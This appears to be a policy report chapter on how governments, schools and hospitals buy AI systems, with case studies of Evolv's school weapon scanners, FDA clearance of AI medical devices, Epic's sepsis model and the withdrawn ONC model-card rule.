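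A non-expert could enforce the rule that stopped this purchase, because anyone can tell that a vendor has refused to provide an error rate, even without the training to interpret one. But a vendor could satisfy the rule with a useless number, such as 90% accuracy in tests it doesn't describe.

The researchers recruited a small sample, mostly from larger cities, through personal contacts. They did not interview vendors, who might have described the same refusals differently. The interviews ended in June 2024, when cities were only starting to write rules for AI, so some cities have probably improved since.

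### Correcting an unfair system from outside

A vendor's honest answer may reveal a problem that the buyer wants to fix. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a college could fix problems in an early-warning system, which predicts which students are unlikely to finish their course so that advisers can offer them help. Colleges usually buy these systems from vendors, and they can see and adjust the predictions but can't change the model.

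The researchers had the records of 168,550 students at a public college in Ontario. They could not experiment on the college's own system, so they trained a model of the same general type and treated it as if a vendor controlled it. They applied six published methods for making predictions fairer between groups without altering the model.

The correction methods moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing them. Before correction, the model correctly predicted success for 96.6% of the women who went on to succeed and 93.1% of the men. One method raised both figures above 99%, almost closing the gap, by predicting success for nearly everyone. Among students who did not succeed, the share wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. The system would not have alerted advisers to these students.

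Two other methods, as the researchers implemented them, favored the smaller group, assuming it was disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. One of these methods removed another 706 international students from the advisers' list. A fourth method brought the groups close to equal by flagging about half of all students, far more than the advisers could see.

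These results come from one college and a copy of its system, and the researchers had to adapt some of the methods, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But a vendor that used the first method could truthfully write on a FactSheet that it had nearly eliminated the gap between men and women. The college should therefore ask what share of struggling students the system misses in each group. It can also calculate this from its own records once enough students have graduated or dropped out. Since the college can't fix the model, it needs a contract that requires the vendor to.

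### Evolv's scanners in Utica

Evolv Technology sells walk-through security scanners that use sensors and AI to distinguish weapons from harmless objects such as keys. Its chief executive repeatedly said the scanners could recognise "all the guns, all the bombs, and all the large tactical knives", according to The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023). In March 2022 the school board in Utica, New York, bought scanners for 13 schools for $3.7 million, according to the BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*.

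Brian Nolan, who became acting superintendent that October, told the local radio station WIBX 950 that Evolv had clearly informed the district that the system was not meant to detect knives, but that the previous superintendent had told the board the system would stop all weapons. However, Nolan also accused the company of backtracking about knives when he spoke to The Intercept. If what he told WIBX is right, the vendor gave a usable answer that never reached the board members who voted. The board could have prevented that by asking Evolv for a written list of what the scanners might miss.

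It could also have asked for independent tests, though these might have misled it. Evolv advertised a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) describes the FTC's later allegation that Evolv had helped design the experiment and had worked with the center to remove unfavorable findings. The Intercept found that Evolv had paid for the research, and that the public version left out the scanners' failures to detect knives and a handgun. Evolv said it had removed information for security reasons. A list of weapons that get through would indeed help an attacker, but the company could have shown districts the full report in confidence. A buyer who knows nothing about scanners can still ask who paid for a report, whether the vendor edited it, and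 whether there is a longer version.

The board's best option was a simple trial. The BBC reported that in earlier testing Evolv's scanner had missed large knives in about 10 of 24 walk-throughs (42%). If the scanners in Utica missed knives at the same rate, a police officer who walked through five times with a large knife would have had a 93% chance of getting past at least once.

An officer did something similar by accident at a parents' evening in October 2022, when he walked through a scanner twice wearing his service revolver and it did not alert either time. Evolv told the district to raise the sensitivity to the highest level, after which the system identified a seven-year-old's lunch box as a bomb. Once the scanner had missed the revolver, the district should have gone back to searching bags until someone had retested the scanners. On 31 October a student carried a knife more than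 nine inches long through the scanners and stabbed another student several times.

The district replaced the scanners at its high school with ordinary metal detectors for $250,000, but said it couldn't afford to replace those at its other schools. Staff later found three knives on pupils at those schools, each time because somebody had reported them.

New York State reimbursed 93% of the original purchase, so the district's share was only about $260,000. Suppose a proper trial would have cost the district $20,000. If the district had been paying the full $3.7 million, the trial would have been worthwhile even with only a 1% chance of preventing a wasted purchase. With a share of $260,000, that chance had to be at least 8%. A trial was probably still worth paying for in Utica, but the subsidy made the financial case for it much weaker.

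### Why other districts kept buying

Other schools bought the scanners after the stabbing. Baltimore's schools signed a four-year contract worth $5.46 million in 2024, while the FTC was investigating Evolv's marketing, according to Government Technology. So the lack of public information about failures can't fully explain these purchases. Some districts may have cared mainly about guns, and in January 2023 a scanner detected a handgun that a student was bringing into a North Carolina school. Boards may also value the reassurance the scanners provide. In a video made by one district, a student said of the scanners, "I know that I'm not going to be threatened with any firearms".

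Donald Maye of IPVM, a research company that tests security equipment, told Louisville Public Media (2023) that school staff "have to rely on people who are selling it". Evolv says it has always encouraged customers to test the technology independently and talk to other users, NBC Chicago reported. This is good advice, but the usual kind of trial doesn't show how many weapons the scanners miss, because nobody searches the people they let through. When New York City tried the scanners at 20 subway and train stations in 2024, they raised 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans and found 12 knives and no guns, according to heise online's *US regulator*. The city could calculate that there were nearly ten false alarms for every knife, but not how many weapons got through. To find that out, a buyer has to send in testers carrying weapons, as a hospital plants errors to see whether an AI checker catches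 them.

### The FTC's settlement with Evolv

In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv of deceiving customers by claiming, among other things, that its scanners would detect all weapons and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. Evolv's scanners were then in more than 800 schools. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a court approved the terms on 5 December (FTC, *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, 2024). Evolv now needs reliable evidence for any claims it makes about accuracy, false alarms or test results. Evolv (2024) said the case was about "past marketing language" and that the FTC had not challenged the core efficacy of its products.

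The order also gave schools 60 days to cancel their contracts, but only those made between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023. Utica's board approved its purchase in March 2022, so its contract may have been weeks too early to qualify. Schools got no refunds. Ferguson explained that under a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the law the FTC was using allows it to stop future harm but not to recover money. He thought even the right to cancel was "on the very edge of" the FTC's authority, and a fellow commissioner, Holyoak, thought it went too far.

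The order excluded any school that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, presumably because the FTC thought those schools had been able to judge for themselves. But scanning ordinary pupils for a month teaches a school about false alarms and queues and almost nothing about missed weapons, as in New York's subway.

Evolv (2025) announced in March that 60 of the 65 eligible customers had kept their contracts, and that four of them had bought more scanners. The company took this as a sign that customers were satisfied. Many may have been, but a district that cancelled would have had to buy and install something else, and even the five that cancelled asked to keep their scanners until the end of the school year. The notice also told customers only that the FTC considered some of the marketing misleading, and gave no detection or false alarm rates. The retention rate is therefore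 a poor test of whether schools would buy differently if they had good information.

### Rules and contract terms

Most public contracts for AI contain very little about AI itself. *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports an analysis of thousands of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, which found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These percentages are slightly hard to interpret, because a contract with one strong transparency clause among fifty ordinary ones would score only 2%. But some contracts last a decade or more, so a state that omits a provision may have to wait a long time to add it.

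The article proposes standard clauses on responsible AI, closer review of riskier systems, and compulsory fact sheets whenever a state awards or renews a contract. Cities can already borrow clauses from the GovAI Coalition, whose draft agreement requires vendors to plan for AI incidents, fix the problems, and let the city monitor and audit the system. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues interviewed intended to adopt only the parts that mattered most to them. The terms also don't cover tools that employees buy by card or use for free, because the city accepts the vendor's own terms for those.

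National rules can be short-lived. While Johnson and colleagues were doing their interviews, the Biden administration introduced requirements for federal agencies that use AI, and the Trump administration has since revoked those requirements.

A compulsory fact sheet would stop vendors from ignoring the questions, but they could still answer as vaguely as they do now. Narrower questions might help more. A state could ask how many of the last 1,000 outputs contained a serious error, who counted them, and where the outputs came from. New York City's law on hiring tools is a partial precedent, since every auditor must report the same kind of ratio. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest studying whether such specific requirements produce better answers, and whether compulsory disclosure encourages or discourages openness.

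There is little evidence that any of these rules changed what governments bought. The clearest case is the IT director who turned down the secretive vendor. Four of the employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed described rejecting AI systems because they cost too much, so price may still stop more purchases than safety does.

Nobody seems to have compared purchases made with and without a review, although the price thresholds for review would make this possible. If a city reviews only purchases above $10,000, researchers could compare tools that cost slightly less with tools that cost slightly more, and see which group drew more complaints or was cancelled more often. They would need to watch for vendors that set their price at, for example, $9,900 to avoid the review.

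### Buying and testing together

Cities that buy together have more power to demand answers. Suppose a vendor earns $50,000 from each city and thinks that publishing its test results would cost it $300,000 in lost business elsewhere. It will refuse one city and give up the sale, but it has a reason to agree if seven cities make the same demand.

Governments already pool their purchases through cooperative agreements, in which one state negotiates a contract and other governments adopt it. This spares small towns from negotiating, but the Federation of American Scientists warns that it can lock many governments into the same bad terms. Johnson and colleagues found that cities often adopted such contracts without adding anything on AI. Each city may assume that the lead state checked the product, but the lead state has little reason to pay for checks that mostly benefit the others unless they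 contribute. A 0.5% fee on $100 million of purchases would raise $500,000, enough for a serious evaluation.

Governments could share tests even if they buy separately. Johnson and colleagues point out that many public-sector uses of AI have no standard tests, which is partly why vendors report results on their own data. If 100 members of the GovAI Coalition each contributed 30 real questions from residents, with answers checked by their staff, the coalition would have 3,000 questions for testing any chatbot. If a chatbot gave no dangerous answers, its true rate of dangerous answers on similar questions would probably be below one in 1,000. Vendors could read the questions during the test, so the coalition would have to replace them after each use.

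Sharing test results helps most with rare failures. If each of the 65 districts that could cancel their Evolv contracts had sent a tester through 24 times with a large knife, they would have had 1,560 results in total. If the scanners had caught every knife, that would have been enough to show a miss rate below about 0.2%. Utica needed much less testing to find out that its scanners missed knives. An officer with a knife could have done it in a few minutes before the board voted, and a neighboring district that had already run this test could have shared the result for free.

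## Does approval before sale spare the buyer the check? Evidence from medical devices

No public agency had to approve Evolv's scanners before Utica's school board could buy them. By contrast, a vendor can't legally sell a hospital in the United States AI that finds tumours on scans until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised it. Supporters of certification want something similar for other kinds of AI. The vendor can't decline the review or choose a more lenient reviewer, and the FDA can demand test results that the vendor wouldn't publish.

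Hospitals use drugs without running their own trials, and if approval works, they should be able to treat AI tools much the same way. But critics say the FDA requires far less evidence for most AI devices than for drugs, and never reviews many of the tools that advise doctors.

### How the FDA authorises AI devices

The FDA has three main routes to market for medical devices. The strictest, premarket approval, is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. The De Novo route is for new kinds of devices with lower risk, and the maker also has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. For the third route, 510(k) clearance, the maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate.

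Nearly all AI devices take the third route, 510(k) clearance. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, 1,376 (96%) of them by this route. The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a software company.

Clearance therefore means that a device does roughly the same job as an older one, about as safely. It doesn't normally require clinical data (Healthcare Brew, 2025), so if the older device had little evidence behind it, the new one may too. Small losses could also add up. If the FDA accepted each new device that found up to two percentage points fewer tumours than its predicate, the fifth new device could miss ten more tumours in every hundred than the original. The two-point figure is invented, and many new devices are surely better than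 their predicates, but a hospital that sees only the latest comparison can't tell whether losses have accumulated.

Clearance still removes a lot of risk. On its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA says it reviews each device's overall safety and effectiveness, including whether the maker's study suits the intended use. A product that didn't work would have trouble getting cleared. Makers must also report serious malfunctions after the sale, and the FDA publishes those reports along with recalls. A school that buys marking software has no comparable system of review and reporting.

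Hospitals have reason to rely on clearance, because they often can't judge a company by its earlier products. Of the 740 companies with an authorised AI device, 502 have only one. But clearance gives those companies little reason to do more than the FDA requires. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) argues that investors value startups for getting clearance rather than for helping patients, and that insurers pay for cleared devices regardless of the evidence on outcomes. A company that runs an expensive trial may earn nothing extra from it.

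### The evidence that hospitals can see

In 2024, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found no published clinical validation data for about 43% of 521 FDA-authorised AI devices. Chouffani El Fassi told MedTech Dive that many of these technologies "legally did not need" such data, but that its absence could slow adoption.

A newer count gives almost the same share. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices authorised by August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 and none for 218, and the information was missing for the other 180. For 44% of the devices, then, a hospital could not have confirmed that a study existed. The two teams counted many of the same devices but classified them differently, so the figures can't show a trend.

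Where a study exists, the FDA's public summary often leaves out what a hospital would want to know. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices authorised up to 2023. Fewer than half of the summaries gave the sample size, and the median size in those was 300. Only 31 summaries (4.5%) described the demographics of the people studied. A hospital whose patients are mostly over 75 usually couldn't tell from the summary whether the device had been tested on anyone like them.

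Abulibdeh and colleagues applied the strictest test by looking for registered trials of 1,357 devices, and found them for 34. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Most of the others measured accuracy. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34, and nine enrolled fewer than 100 people.

The figure of three in 1,357 probably makes the problem look worse than it is for a buyer. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through links in the FDA's own summaries, so they would have missed unregistered or unpublished studies. Many devices also do a narrow job, such as measuring the size of the heart on a scan. To know whether that measurement is right, a hospital needs a good accuracy study but not a trial that counts deaths. The researchers also did not compare these devices with ordinary ones, which may have equally thin evidence.

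All these studies count only publicly available evidence. The FDA warns that its summaries "do not include most of the information" that companies may submit, so some clearances probably rest on better evidence than they appear to. The hospital has to take that on trust, because approval gives the vendor's private information to the FDA but not to the buyer.

### What recalls show

If clearance without clinical evidence lets bad devices through, devices cleared this way should fail more often. Two teams have tested this by looking at recalls.

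Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, of which 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and whether the clearance was recent, the researchers found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it.

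Ren and colleagues found fewer recalled devices, 43 of 903, and a less certain link between clinical studies and recalls. Companies had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical study and 7.8% of those without one, but most of that gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for many other features. They then estimated a 3.7% chance of recall in the first year for a typical device with a study, against 4.9% for one without. The uncertainty ranges for the two estimates overlap almost entirely.

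The researchers may have adjusted for too much. They controlled for safety problems that users had reported, but if a lack of testing causes those problems and the problems lead to recalls, this hides part of the harm. The link between missing evidence and recalls is probably real, but its size is unknown.

Recalls also happen only when somebody notices a fault, so a tool that misses one tumour in ten may never be recalled. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible reason is that more hospitals use their products, so more people can spot the faults. Makers can also fix software with an update without issuing a recall, and Lee and colleagues couldn't count those fixes. This may partly explain why Ren and colleagues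 found that 2.1% of software-only devices had been recalled, compared with 12.1% of those that combined software with equipment.

Among recalled devices, users most often reported problems with how people used the device, including in ways the maker hadn't expected. The FDA can't review that in advance because it depends on the hospital's training and staffing.

A purchasing officer can search for a product's name in the FDA's database of reported problems and in the safety notices that European regulators publish, which takes a few minutes and no technical knowledge. Ren and colleagues searched both sources. Companies had recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both and 22 (2.7%) of the 826 that appeared in neither. Some reports will have been filed after a recall, so the records can't be treated as a forecast of recalls.

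### Software that the FDA doesn't review

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from FDA regulation. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, such as those from diagnostic tests (Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026)). It must work from medical information, such as a patient's record, and must advise a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely mainly on the software (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026)). A tool that finds tumours on a scan therefore needs authorisation, while one that suggests a drug based on the patient's notes may not.

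The FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions in January 2026. It no longer intends to act against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate", a phrase it didn't define. Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) describes similar leniency for some prediction software. The agency didn't ask for public comment before making these changes, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size.

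The last condition assumes that the user can do the checking. That is reasonable when software recommends a dose and cites the guideline it came from, but much less so when a model combines dozens of measurements into a risk score, because a doctor can read the list of measurements and still be unable to tell whether the score is right. The boundary also depends partly on what the vendor intends the software to do and how it presents its advice, so a vendor can partly opt out of the mandatory system by designing its product to avoid review.

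The FDA has not yet settled its approach to devices that use generative AI. In a discussion paper, it asked for views on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known failure of a clinical prediction tool involved software that had not gone through FDA review. Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic health records, offered its customers a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff when the risk was high. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that more than half of US hospitals deployed the model.

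In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's patients. The model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of everyone admitted. Epic had given customers a range for the model's AUC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. The AUC the Michigan team measured was well below that range.

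If 70 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis, the model would raise alerts for 180 patients, of whom 23 would have sepsis. Staff would have to investigate about eight alerts to find one case, and would get no alert for the other 47 patients with sepsis. Choosing 180 patients at random would find about 13 cases, so the model was better than chance, but not by enough to rely on.

Michigan could have discovered this with a small sample. Sepsis is common enough that a hospital discharging 20,000 patients a year would see 50 cases in about two weeks. If the model caught a third of them, the hospital could be 95% confident that the true share was between roughly 20% and 46%, which would be enough to reject any claim that the model caught most cases. The hard part is finding people with the expertise to decide which patients really had sepsis and when it began, then extract the scores the model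 gave before that moment. Hundreds of hospitals had the patients, but few had people with the skills and time to do that.

Epic revised the model in 2022, adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relying less on whether doctors had already ordered antibiotics. The old model had been partly detecting that doctors were already worried, and a later test at Michigan found that it did much worse when researchers counted only the predictions it made before treatment started. Epic also recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it. That should make the model more accurate, but it also makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence about the version running at another.

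### Hospitals that test for themselves

A 2025 analysis of a national survey by Paige Nong and colleagues suggests that Michigan was not unusual in testing a model but had more resources than most. Most American hospitals that used predictive models said they had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients, and fewer had checked for bias. Hospitals that were in better financial health or built some of their own models were more likely to do so. The hospitals reported their own practices, and "checked" could mean anything from a full study to a brief look at a dashboard.

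Hospitals without such staff therefore depend most on approval, which is weakest at showing whether a tool suits them. Tinglong Dai, one of Lee's co-authors, told Healthcare Brew that users need to understand the difference between reported and real-world performance. The article also cites a 2025 review that found AI programs with strong evidence before sale "frequently" did worse in varied real settings.

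This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the product. A device might correctly flag 90% of patients with a disease and correctly clear 90% of those without it. At a specialist centre where 20% of patients have the disease, 69% of its alerts will be right. At a community hospital where 2% have it, only about 16% will be, because there are many more healthy patients to flag by mistake for each sick one. The vendor could truthfully advertise the same accuracy to both. A regulator can't do this calculation for the community hospital without knowing what share of its patients have the disease, but the hospital can do it on paper if the vendor supplies the two 90% figures.

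The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance on AI tools in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up formal oversight of AI, look for evidence that a tool works on patients like theirs, and keep monitoring it. The two organisations also planned a voluntary certification of how hospitals manage AI. It might reassure patients, but hospitals would still have to choose between vendors themselves.

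### The federal label for predictive tools

Software that the FDA does not regulate still has to work with electronic health records, which gave another federal office a way to regulate it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record systems, and hospitals need certified systems to take part in some Medicare programs.

ONC applied the lemons argument to healthcare in a blog post, *Back to the Future*. It pointed to users who had discovered too late that their models were inaccurate or biased. It thought uncertainty about quality might also explain why simple models from decades ago were still in use. It had seen many companies enter and leave the market, but it didn't claim that the good ones were being driven out.

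The post discussed two remedies, certification and disclosure, comparing disclosure to the vehicle history reports that made it harder to overcharge for a damaged car. It also warned that disclosure might not be enough. American bank regulators issued guidance on validating financial models in 2000, and after the 2008 crisis they broadened it to cover how well each bank manages its models. A bank that buys a model needs people who understand it.

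ONC then chose to require disclosure. From January 2025, certified software that included a predictive tool had to give its users 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule. The facts included who had built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on, and how well it had performed in tests. People called this disclosure the AI "model card". Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

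Both requirements end on 28 December 2026 under a final rule that ONC announced on 26 October, part of a wider deregulation that the government expects to save $1.55 billion. ONC had proposed in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria. It dropped 14, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the result as significantly scaled back. The final rule still removes the model card requirement.

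ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that compliance was a burden that discouraged investment. ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

The first reason is true, but a doctor on a night shift was never the most useful reader of the cards. Most of the public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards were for the hospital staff who choose software and oversee its safety. Still, nobody seems to have shown that the cards changed what hospitals bought in the two years they existed, and vendors could fill them in as vaguely as many did the GovAI FactSheet.

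ONC's argument about the FDA is weaker. Congress exempted some software from FDA review on the condition that doctors can examine the basis for its advice, and the model card gave hospitals some of the information they need to do that. ONC has now removed the card, partly on the grounds that safety is the FDA's job. For tools outside the FDA's review, neither office will check the product or require the vendor to describe it.

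The change also lets researchers test the theory of voluntary disclosure. If Grossman and Milgrom were right, vendors with good results will keep publishing their cards in 2027, and hospitals will become suspicious of vendors that stop. If most vendors stop and lose no customers, that would support the lemons view. Researchers would need to save copies of the cards before the end of December for the comparison.

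### PIP and Europe's private certifiers

In the European Union, which has no equivalent of the FDA for medical devices, organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk products. National governments designate these organisations, but many are private companies, and the manufacturer chooses and pays them, as plants in Gujarat once chose and paid their pollution auditors.

The worst known failure of this system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold breast implants in many countries. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, reviewed its documents and inspected its quality procedures. PIP had declared that it used medical-grade silicone gel, but it filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. It hid this from the inspectors, who announced their visits in advance. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons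 reported unusual numbers of ruptures. A French court later convicted PIP's founder.

PIP had gone bankrupt, so some of the women sued TÜV Rheinland. In a German patient's case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. They had to act only once they had evidence that something might be wrong. The court left each country's law to decide when a negligent certifier must pay damages. German courts rejected the patient's claim, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

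Neither a patient nor a surgeon could have identified the gel by looking at a new implant, so both had to rely on the certificate, as non-expert buyers do. Records of PIP's silicone purchases might have exposed the fraud, but the certifier didn't have to read them. The EU has since tightened its rules and now requires notified bodies to make unannounced inspections. But a hospital can't tell from the certificate how thorough those inspections are, and an injured patient's chance of compensation may still depend on which country they sue in.

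The American system also lets private organisations accredited by the FDA review some devices. Of the 903 AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 437 were eligible for this kind of review. Companies recalled 5.5% of the eligible devices and 4.1% of the rest. After adjustment, the eligible devices appeared less likely to be recalled, but chance could explain either result. The data don't show how many eligible devices were reviewed this way.

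### What approval leaves to the hospital

Once a device is approved, a hospital doesn't have to check whether it is a fake or performs far worse than older devices. The table lists the questions that remain for a cleared device and for advisory software that the FDA doesn't review.

| What the hospital wants to know | Device with 510(k) clearance | Advisory software outside FDA review |
|---|---|---|
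| Has an outsider examined it? | Yes, mostly by comparing it with an older device | Only if the vendor or a customer arranged it |
| Can the hospital read the evidence? | A public summary, often without details of the patients | From 28 December, whatever the vendor agrees to provide |
| Does it work on patients like ours? | Usually unknown | Usually unknown |
| Will faults at other hospitals become public? | Often, through problem reports and recalls | Only if someone publishes them |
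| Is it still the same product after an update? | The FDA must clear major changes, unless it approved a plan for them in advance | The vendor decides what to tell customers |

Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 facts from the model card into their contracts and ask for them again with every update. An administrator could do this, because the list already exists. A small hospital would find it harder to insist, since a vendor that no longer has to prepare the cards may not want to prepare them for one customer.

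Hospitals can also record how often their staff overrule a tool. Medicare, the American federal health insurance scheme for older people, recently did something similar as a buyer. It is running a trial in six states in which AI vendors help decide whether it will pay for certain treatments. The vendors earn part of their fee from the money that refusals save. According to Nonalgorithmic, records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit show that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months, over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate refusals. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human review, so the reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

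Medicare did not need access to the models to find this out. Its reviewers were already making the final decisions, so it only had to compare those decisions with the models' answers. A hospital could do the same with sepsis alerts that its doctors dismiss. But, as with Evolv's scanners, somebody would also have to check some of the patients who triggered no alert.
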